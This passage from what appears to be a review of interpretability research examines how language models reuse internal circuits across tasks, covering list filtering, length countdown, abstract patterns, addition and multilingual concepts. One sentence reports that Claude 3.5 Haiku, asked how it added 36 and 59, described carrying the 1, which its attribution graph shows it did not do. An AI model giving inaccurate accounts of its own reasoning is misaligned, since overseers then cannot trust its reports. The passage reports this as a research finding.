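The researchers had found these heads using types of object, then tested them on other conditions.

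| Condition | Success rate of the patch |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhyme with a given word | 4% |

The heads also worked well when the list had a different layout or was in another language. They seem to search by meaning, since they were almost useless for rhymes.

Heads found with one of the four selection tasks usually worked in the other three, with success rates of at least 70%, although those found with multiple choice did less well. None of these sets of heads worked for counting, so the fruit-counting patch in the example above would probably fail in this model. Heads found with counting worked to some extent in the selection tasks.

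Between most tasks, the conditions transferred slightly less well than the heads did. The exceptions were the tasks of naming the first or last item that fits, which relied on many of the same heads as the other selection tasks but whose queries worked poorly in other tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the query may mix the condition with information about the task.

Ablation results fit this pattern. On questions the model had answered correctly, blocking the filter heads cut accuracy to 22.5% on basic selection and 0.4% on multiple choice, while blocking random heads had almost no effect. Accuracy fell only to 90% on counting and barely fell on checking whether an item was present.

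If the question comes before the list, a model can also do the same selection task by checking each item as it reads it and marking the ones that fit. Patching filter heads between two prompts of this kind had almost no effect, although the model was 99.3% accurate with either order. To test for the marks, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced each item's activations with those from a prompt that asked a different question. They chose the questions so that only one item carried a mark, and that item was not the right answer to either of the two main prompts. When the question came first, the model chose the marked item.

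So moving the question is enough to change which mechanism the model mainly uses. Training that improved the filter heads might therefore help much less with prompts that put the question first.

### Counting down to a length

Some tasks require a model to track how much room it has left, such as writing a sentence of exactly ten words. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) traces how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct does this. The model had to write sentences of a given length that ended in a given word, such as "telescope". It almost always hit targets of up to ten words, and at 24 words its median error was less than four words.

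To find where the model kept the target length, Dunefsky and colleagues used pairs of prompts that asked for the same last word but different sentence lengths. Suppose one prompt asks for 12 words ending in "telescope", the other asks for 8, and the model's first seven words are the same for both. They would cut off the longer sentence after the seventh word, insert activations from the 8-word prompt, and measure the logit of "telescope". A large rise meant the model was now ready to end the sentence at eight words.

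They patched one layer at a time, either at the number or at the token after it, "-word". Patching "-word" had a strong effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and very little after that, which suggests that heads in layer 18 pass the length on to later positions. Only three heads in that layer took much information from "-word". One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third was strongest at the end. Their combined output rose smoothly and peaked just before the target length in both short and long sentences.

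In ordinary text, a model often has to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues studied this with random strings in base64, a format that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The first two strings in a prompt had the same length, so the model could expect the third to match. The closing marks of these strings carried the length. When the researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, almost as accurately as if it had read the shorter strings.

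Dunefsky and colleagues next compared how the model represents length in different kinds of text. The three heads share one set of keys, so one vector at each position encodes the target length for all of them. The researchers collected these vectors from instructions to write a sentence, from base64 strings and from DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of text, they found the length in another whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. The matching lengths lay close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

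The slope of the line gives the number of characters that corresponds to one word. If the slope were two, for example, the vector for 10 words would be most similar to the vector for 20 characters. If the tasks share a mechanism, inserting the vector for 10 words at the closing marks of the strings should then make the next string end at 20 characters. Dunefsky and colleagues did not run this test. They patched only within one kind of text, and they did not remove the three heads to see which tasks the model then did worse on. Their evidence that the tasks share a mechanism comes mainly from the similarity of the vectors.

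Such evidence can mislead, because a network may represent something without using it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. D gives the position of the digit, counting from zero at the right, and the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

A natural way to compute the formula is to start with the rounded-down quotient ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋. A linear readout could recover this quotient from the activations at the token for D with an R² of 0.96, though much of it was readable even before training. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions received from that token with information patched in from other prompts. Patching from a prompt with a different N or B never changed the answer, but patching from one with a different D made the model give that prompt's answer 99.8% of the time. So the answer positions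 took only D from this token, even though the quotient was there too.

### Why the lengths lie on a curve

The three countdown heads have to detect when the current position is close to the target length. Their queries represent the position and their keys represent the length, and the attention score depends on the dot product of the two. If the lengths lay along a straight line, the score would keep rising or falling as the target length increased, so it could not peak at a match.

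Putting them on a curve solves this problem. In a simplified version, position p and length L are both points on a circle, with a small fixed angle θ between neighboring numbers:

query = (cos θp, sin θp)

key = (cos θL, sin θL)

query · key = cos θ(p − L)

The score is now highest when p equals L and falls on either side, at least until the points are half a circle apart. If a head shifts all its queries forward by three steps, its score peaks three positions before the end, so the model can detect that the end is near.

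Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar arrangement for strings of 5 to 49 characters. The keys and the queries each lay on a curve. In two of the heads, the query for each position was most similar to the key for about the same length. The third head was skewed toward longer targets, as expected from its early activity. These curves bend in more dimensions than a circle does. As the position moves away from the target length, the similarity drops and then rises slightly. This ripple can appear when a curve has to fit into fewer dimensions than it would otherwise occupy.

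Gurnee and colleagues had already described the same geometry in 2025 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, where it helps to place line breaks correctly in fixed-width text. Dunefsky and colleagues take the match as evidence that different models share the mechanism. That is plausible, and an attention head may have few other good ways to compare two numbers.

However, if networks readily learn this geometry, a single network could learn it twice, as Csordás and colleagues' networks did with addition. The same shape in two tasks would then be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Two separate copies are less likely in Llama, because the same heads use the compared vectors as keys.

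### Searching ordinary text for other uses

After finding the countdown heads with one task, Dunefsky and colleagues looked for other uses of them in ordinary text. They built a probe by taking the average attention output of layer 18 at a fixed distance, such as two words, from the end of the planned sentences and subtracting the average at all other positions. The probe's dot product with the attention output at any other token shows how much that token resembles one that is two words from the end.

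They ran these probes on 10,000 samples from a large text collection and on 5,000 chatbot conversations. A language model summarized the passages that produced strong responses, and the researchers picked out the interesting ones.

The probes responded near the end of tweets in news articles, where the model would have to recognize a tweet to expect a 280-character limit. They also responded near the end of table cells padded to equal width, and of SHA-256 hashes, which are always 64 characters long. Other examples included a haiku, a number rounded to a set number of digits, and a list of coin tosses whose length a chatbot announced in advance. The search also found DNA sequences of equal length, which gave the researchers the idea for their experiments with repeated strings.

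This makes it likely that the heads are useful well beyond the original task, but the researchers chose the examples by hand and did not test whether the model needed the heads in each one. A search that starts from known heads also can't find other mechanisms for tracking length. A search based on filter heads could miss the marks a model puts on list items when the question comes first.

Counting down is a narrow operation, like the addition that a Llama model reuses for months and hours. Improving it might help a model align a table or finish a haiku, but not decide what to write in either.

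### Variables in abstract patterns

Treating tokens as variables could be useful for a wider range of problems. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1 70B on prompts that gave examples, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by the incomplete "ks ixe". These examples follow the pattern ABA, so the correct answer is "ks". Other prompts used the pattern ABB. The tokens were random, so the model could not rely on knowing what usually follows them, but it was right 95% of the time.

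Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head that together explain how the model does this:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, mostly in early layers, connect the last token of each example with its earlier copy and record whether it plays the role of A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use these records to predict which role comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the new example and raise its logit.

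To separate roles from tokens, Yang and colleagues reordered the tokens of each ABA prompt to make an ABB prompt with the same right answer, "ks". Copying the answer from one prompt to the other would not change the model's answer, but inserting the record of the B role into the ABA prompt should push the model toward "ixe". A few heads had this effect.

The symbolic induction heads were mostly the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two scores. The symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.11 with the standard test for induction heads.

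Yang and colleagues then tried two other tasks. In one, the model had to continue changes to letter strings, such as "i j k" to "i j l". In the other, it had to complete pairs of synonyms or antonyms. Both tasks involved the same three stages in the same order, but not always the same heads. The table shows how closely the heads' scores on one task matched their scores on another.

| Kind of head | Patterns and letter strings | Synonyms or antonyms and letter strings | Synonyms or antonyms and patterns |
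|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Retrieval | 0.43 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the same heads mattered in the same proportions. The measured correlations suggest that the model uses a similar procedure for all three tasks but carries it out with partly different heads. The scores for symbolic induction differed even more between synonyms and antonyms, with a correlation of −0.63. Yang and colleagues did not patch activations from one task into another, so it isn't clear whether a head that matters in two tasks carries the same information in both. If most of the heads differ, training on letter strings might do little to improve performance on synonyms, even though the procedure is similar.

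There is better evidence that the mechanism carries over between prompts with different numbers of examples. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, patched activations between such prompts. This raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none.

A network can also combine symbol abstraction heads with a different way of producing the answer. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch on similar patterns. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but completed the pattern without symbolic induction and retrieval heads. They rotated the vectors for the two new tokens so that the right one ended up in the part of the residual stream that determines the output.

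The variety of the training data strongly affected whether the models represented roles in this way. Li and Webb replaced the average activation for role A with the one for role B, or the reverse, and measured how often the model switched to the other rule. After training with 100 different tokens and two rules, models could complete new patterns correctly, but the swap changed their answer only 5% of the time. With ten rules, it did so 95% of the time. A model can therefore learn a task well without developing a mechanism it could reuse elsewhere, and more varied training may make such a mechanism more likely.

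## Arithmetic: predicting transfer from the use of a shared circuit

Addition is a good task for testing whether a shared circuit predicts transfer. Researchers have studied in some detail how language models add, and the same sum can appear in digits, words, a table or a question about dates. If a model adds the same way in all of these forms, its use of the addition circuit should help predict which ones it gets right.

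### How a model adds 36 and 59

Many models read and write a number such as 95 as a single token. They have to produce the whole answer at once, so they can't work out the last digit first and then carry, as people do on paper.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. A number a has a position along the line and, for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, a position on a circle:

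(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

Each circle works like a clock face that takes T steps to go around. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 86 are all at the same point, so this circle records the last digit. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
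| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The circle with period 100 would almost be enough if the model's code were exact, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. The circles with shorter periods separate neighbors much better, and the straight line can distinguish 95 from 195, which share a point on the period-100 circle.

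To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a number's activation from one sum in GPT-J and patched it into a sum with a different number. The real activation raised the logit of the first sum's answer by 8.3, the closest point on the fitted helix raised it by 7.2, and a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. The helix worked less well for whole-number division and for multiplying by 1.5, so these operations may rely partly on another way of encoding numbers.

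In GPT-J, attention heads bring both numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build the code for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Adding angles in this code requires multiplication, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses an identity like this one, but they could not find the step where it does so.

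*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that could supply the multiplication. Each neuron in this model takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. In layer 18, the researchers identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that write to the directions carrying the sum. In questions about dates and times, about 17 of these used one reading for the starting point and the other for the number to add.

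Each of these neurons responds to sums at a regular interval, such as every tenth sum, and writes to the circle with the same period. The neurons for one circle together produce a vector that points to the answer. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons that separate odd from even sums, the model gave more probability to the numbers just above and below the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described arithmetic neurons as a "bag of heuristics" rather than parts of an algorithm. In their account, each neuron follows a simple rule, such as favoring answers between 200 and 290 or answers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Combining neurons that favor answers in the 90s with neurons that favor answers ending in 5 would be enough to solve 36 + 59.

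*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found separate groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, patching the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 made the model answer 573. Such patches produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

They also patched the units group from sums that involve a carry. This made the model much more likely to change the last digit alone than to change it and also add 1 to the tens. The carry therefore seems to depend on another part of the network.

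Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, according to an attribution graph. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together, these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described carrying the 1, which is not the method the graph shows.

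### Where these accounts agree and conflict

In all these accounts, models handle the last digit, or some other remainder, separately from the size of the answer. The circle with period 10 carries the same information as Claude's last-digit path. A neuron that follows a rule about remainders could also be one of several that together set the position on a circle, so the difference between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics may partly be a difference in the scale of description.

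Baeumel and colleagues suggest something similar about their digit groups. In a small check of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit in each layer, they found a neuron in the units group that favors even results and one in the hundreds group that favors results from 900 to 999.

The accounts conflict over carrying. Adding angles on the circle with period 100 handles the carry, because the total already includes it. Separate groups for the units and tens need another mechanism to pass the carry from units to tens. A path that estimates the size of the sum, like the one in Claude, could do this, but Baeumel and colleagues did not look for one.

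The reported circuits also range in size from 28 neurons in one layer to about 60% of the MLP neurons across many layers. Much of this difference probably comes from how the neurons were selected. Feucht and colleagues chose neurons that write strongly to a few directions that carry the sum, while Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons whose activity distinguishes one pair of digits from another. A neuron's activity can do this even if the neuron contributes little to the answer.

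Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models, which can apparently share a number code but use it differently. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, compared the vectors that eight models use for number tokens and found the same dominant periods in all of them. But Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied how models decide which of two numbers is larger and found consistent circuits only within the Qwen family. Models from other families did the task quite differently.

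### Addition in texts that are not sums

The Claude feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 is also active in texts with no plus sign. In one table of astronomical measurements, it is active where the model must predict the minute an observation ends. The observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts minute 45.

The same feature helps the model predict years in academic references. To give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has the same function in references as in ordinary sums.

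Feucht and colleagues found even more direct evidence in questions such as "What is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same method for weekdays and for hours on a 24-hour clock. The model does not count around a circle of twelve months, even though language models represent months that way.

The researchers tested this by patching only the directions that carry the result. When they patched these from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such patches worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time.

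Patching from a question about months into a sum made the model give the month question's underlying total in over 60% of cases, including answers that were exactly 100 too high. Questions with the answer "March" could produce either 3 or 15, depending on the numbers in the question. The model had therefore kept the full total, since 3 and 15 would share a position on a circle with twelve positions.

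Almost all the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28 that mattered for addition. Removing those 28 neurons cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

However, better addition would not always improve answers to calendar questions. Feucht and colleagues also patched from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, and 63% of these patches revealed the correct total. When asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, the model could reach 30 but fail to convert it to June. More training on addition would probably do little to fix such errors, but practice at converting totals to months might help a lot.

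Feucht and colleagues did not trace how the model makes this conversion. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forward, so it isn't clear whether the model uses the same neurons for "four months before July".

Another way to test reuse is to move an addition circuit into a new network. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a model to add six-digit numbers and copied its attention heads and MLP blocks into a larger model, which they then trained on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model learned to do both operations accurately and used the copied circuits for each.

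A model that learns arithmetic from ordinary text may share less circuitry between addition and subtraction. In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues found that the top 100 neurons for addition and the top 100 for subtraction overlapped by only 9% to 20%, depending on the digit.

### Predicting which forms of a sum a model can solve

A more demanding test is to use the circuit to predict where a model will fail. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was given the same 2,000 problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The problems involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers, and each prompt included one solved example in the same format.

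They found the circuit for each format by applying attribution patching to pairs of problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They measured the model's preference between its own answers to the two problems, whether or not those answers were right. A method that relied on correct answers could find a circuit that the model doesn't use. Each circuit consisted of the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest scores at the last position of the prompt.

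| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not statistically significant) |

A Jaccard overlap of 0.145 means that the two circuits have about a quarter of their neurons in common. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would have an overlap of only about 0.005, although the overlap with an unrelated task's circuit might also exceed that.

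The correlations across models are encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. Larger models, or models trained on more text in a given language, might have both higher overlap and higher accuracy without one causing the other.

The results for individual problems are more convincing because they come from comparing problems within the same model and language. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeral circuit, a total they call the loading. Problems answered correctly had a higher average loading than those answered wrongly in every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

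When the loading was low, the model almost always failed. A high loading made success more likely but far from certain, so the method predicts failure more reliably than success. We would expect this if the circuit is necessary but other steps can still go wrong. For example, Llama got some of the month questions wrong after finding the right total. Štefánik and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary arithmetic and traced up to 94% of errors to particular layers that had overridden a correct result.

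Because attribution patching is an approximation, de Varda and colleagues also patched the numeral circuit directly. They ran the model on the problem with the opposite sign and inserted the circuit's activations from the original problem. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the patch tended to restore more of the original preference on problems the model could solve than on problems it could not. Random neurons from the same layers were much worse predictors of success.

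Further tests on Llama-3.1-8B showed that numerals have no special status. When de Varda and colleagues chose problems so that accuracy was 80% in every format, the circuit from any format helped to predict success in all the others. But a numeral circuit based only on problems the model answered wrongly was almost useless for prediction. These results support the idea that the model uses a common arithmetic circuit to varying degrees across formats.

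An easier way to predict errors is to measure a model's uncertainty by its entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, loading explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English and entropy explained 11.9%. Entropy did much better than loading in Spanish, at 20.4% against 5.3%, and in Italian, at 11.1% against 6.0%.

Loading predicted correctness at least as well as two probes, simple classifiers that de Varda and colleagues trained to do so from the model's activations on 2,000 numeral problems. It also added some information that neither the probes nor entropy provided. Entropy is the better first check for someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, but loading gives more information about where the problem lies.

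De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the method works or when it should fail. They also identified which neurons the formats share but not what those neurons compute, so combining their method with the patching tests that Feucht and colleagues used would be useful.

A low loading could also result from a failure at an earlier step. To add "quarantaquattro" and "ventidue", a model first has to convert the Italian words into its code for 44 and 22. If it can't, the addition circuit doesn't receive the numbers it needs, even if the circuit itself works. Practice with Italian number words would then help much more than practice at addition.

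The experiment involved no training, so it can't show whether improving addition in numerals would also improve addition in words. But it shows that the use of a shared circuit can predict success on individual problems in a new form of a known task, which a simple measure of overlap can't do.

### Repairing a failure with activations from another format

If a model fails because the right information never reaches its addition circuit, inserting that information should fix the answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using plain sums, Python code and word problems.

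They first identified neurons that were important in all three formats. They then found sums that the model got wrong when written plainly but right when written as code or as a word problem. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the successful run into the failed one.

Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of Llama-3-8B's failures on addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of its failures on multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from using a different circuit.

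A simpler explanation for the repairs is that the patch may just have carried over the right answer, which was the same in both runs because they involved the same numbers. The copied neurons were in layer 16 and above, and a probe could read the answer at the last position from layer 19 onward. When Naganna and colleagues labeled the shared addition neurons by the pattern each responded to, almost four in five labels described the result rather than the numbers being added.

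Copying activations from a problem with different numbers would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the model fails on 36 + 59 and the inserted activations come from 20 + 11. If the model now answers 31, the patch has copied the answer from the other problem. If it answers 95, the patch has restored something more general, such as a signal to add the two numbers.

Naganna and colleagues included mismatched numbers in their design but discuss results only for matching numbers and random neurons. Even if mismatched patches repaired nothing, we would still need to know which wrong answers the model gave to settle the question.

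Other experiments suggest the model would answer 31. Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group from one sum into another, in the same model and in many of the same layers, and a digit of the inserted result appeared in the answer. Feucht and colleagues moved whole totals between tasks in a closely related model.

If the patches do carry the answer, the repairs show that the three formats share a code for results and a way of writing them out, but not necessarily the calculation. Naganna and colleagues also found that removing the shared neurons harmed all three formats, but this could happen even if the formats share only the code and the way of writing out results. A better test of whether they share the calculation would patch only the layers before the answer becomes readable.

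### When the circuit changes with the problem

A model may use different circuits even for sums that are all in numerals. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied how much the circuit in Gemma 2 2B changes with the lengths of the two numbers. Each number had one to eight digits, giving 64 combinations of lengths.

For each combination, Sun measured the importance of every edge e:

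c(e) = average change in performance when e is ablated

Two circuits are similar if they rank the edges in nearly the same order, and stability is the average similarity across kinds of problem. Sun counted circuits as equivalent if their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, and at that threshold the combinations formed about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were mostly in a different group from sums with a longer second number.

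These differences matched differences in accuracy. Gemma was right 70% of the time when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but 47% with the numbers in the opposite order. Accuracy was 67% for two six-digit numbers and 22% when the second number had seven digits, which also put the problem in a different group. Within a group, accuracy declined more smoothly as the numbers got longer.

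A stable circuit is desirable only if the problems require the same method. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" doesn't change its value, but the model used a different circuit and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the value, so a change of circuit makes sense. Parentheses affected the model's accuracy much less in these expressions.

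Writing out the reasoning step by step made two larger models' circuits more stable on sports questions and their answers more accurate. Sun divided the questions at random, so the result shows that the circuits varied less between samples, not that the models used one method for different kinds of question.

The link between stability and accuracy could have another cause. Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, so swapping two numbers of different lengths changes which positions the model has to compare. This might change the circuit and, separately, make the sum harder. Sun suggests training models to use more consistent circuits. If such training improved accuracy on sums with a longer second number, without extra examples of those sums, that would be much stronger evidence that sharing a circuit causes the transfer.

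## Concepts shared between languages and what they transfer

Training a language model on a task in one language often improves its performance on the same task in other languages. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) cites several studies that found this. A likely explanation is that the model uses many of the same features in every language, so an improvement made in English also helps in French. There is good evidence that such features exist, but much less that they cause the transfer.

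### Reading, concepts and writing

In the usual account, the network's early layers turn the words of a particular language into concepts, middle layers work with concepts common to many languages, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, proposed an influential version of this account. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's last step too early. If hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and U is the matrix that normally converts the final stream into logits, then

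early prediction = softmax(U hₗ)

where softmax converts logits into probabilities. The result shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Wendler and colleagues tested Llama-2 models, whose training text was almost 90% English, on tasks such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English "flower" had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and that of the Chinese word overtook it only in late layers. Single neurons show a similar division between layers. *On the limited utility of parallel data* cites a finding by Kojima and colleagues (2024) that neurons active for only one language lie mostly in the first and last layers.

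### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew an attribution graph for each prompt. In all three graphs, features for small size and for antonyms led to features for large size. Other features tracked the language of the prompt, and together with the large-size features they produced the right word in that language.

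The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time. For the first two edits, they used features from English prompts, regardless of the language of the prompt they were editing.

| Part | Change | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features replaced with synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Features for small size replaced with features for heat | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
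| Output language | Features for one language replaced with those for another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The three-stage account predicts these results. If the French prompt used its own antonym circuit, synonym features from an English prompt should not have produced a French synonym.

But the graphs leave out part of the mechanism. To change the operation, the researchers had to make the synonym features six times as active as normal. The antonym features also work partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the method cannot trace. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

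To see whether the pattern was general, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and their translations, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the features active in each version at each layer. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The first and last layers had mostly language-specific features, while the middle layers had many more features shared between languages. Sharing was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. The languages in each of these pairs use different scripts, so shared spelling can't explain the increase. But the comparison involved only two models, and each model's features came from its own transcoder, which could account for some of the difference.

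### Averaging a word over several languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether a model represents a concept separately from its language. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, each with five example translations. The first might ask the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last position from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

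| Layer patched | Most likely answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

The instruction to write Italian was in place by layer 12, several layers before the concept appeared. So the model determines the output language before its late layers, even if those layers select the actual word. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite when models recalled facts.

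This result fits two explanations. The model may have a concept of a lemon that is independent of language, or it may have a French version and a circuit that translates from French into Chinese. With ten languages, the first explanation requires ten ways of putting a concept into words, while the second requires 90 translation circuits, one for each ordered pair of languages.

To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues collected the activations for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged them. They then inserted the average in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each activation is the sum of a concept and a language, the average is

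z_book + (z_German + z_Dutch + z_Chinese + z_Spanish + z_Russian) / 5

and the concept survives intact. If the five versions of "book" are separate, the average may mean nothing.

The model was more likely to produce the Chinese translation from the averaged activation than from an activation taken from a single language. Averaging over prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this benefit, so the gain depended on mixing languages. Dumas and colleagues saw the same improvement in five other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Models could also write a good definition of a word from its averaged activation.

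The words were simple, mostly names of things one could draw. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that words with no close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently.

### Grammar

Grammar is a harder test than vocabulary because languages mark number, gender and tense so differently. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each concept and language, they trained a probe to detect the concept in the middle layer, then found the 32 sparse autoencoder features that most influenced the probe.

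For some concepts, different languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. By comparison, the shared features for two different concepts, such as masculine gender and plural number, overlapped by 14% on average.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed from Llama 3 the features that mattered in at least two languages, and the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small group accounted for most of the drop.

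To check that the model uses such features, they also changed individual features while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into the past tense, or a singular into a plural, and it rarely affected other grammatical properties. Some concepts required changing more than one feature. The changes also had to be unnaturally large, which sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

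The degree of sharing was about the same in both models, although over 90% of Llama 3's training text was English and Aya's developers designed it for all 23 languages. Shared grammar therefore apparently doesn't require balanced training data. However, Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on mostly English text. The autoencoders reconstructed other languages well, but they may have missed some features that English doesn't use, which would make sharing look greater than it is.

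Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided this problem by searching each language directly for a single direction that controls a grammatical choice. Suppose b is the activation at some point in "The man near the cabinet", and s is the activation at the same point in "The men near the cabinet". The method learns a direction a, a vector of length 1, such that replacing b with

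b + ((s − b) · a) a

makes the model prefer "are" to "is". The formula changes only the part of the activation that lies along a. The researchers then used the direction learned from English on Italian sentences, to see whether it made the model prefer "sono" to "è".

In tests on 15 languages, three grammatical constructions and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, directions learned in one language generally worked in the others. They worked significantly better there than on controls, such as a different construction. They worked best between languages with similar grammar.

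Model size had no significant effect of its own on sharing, although Boguraev and colleagues had expected smaller models to share more because they have less room for duplicates. This result neither supports nor contradicts the increase seen in Claude, since the four models differed little in size and the study measured sharing differently.

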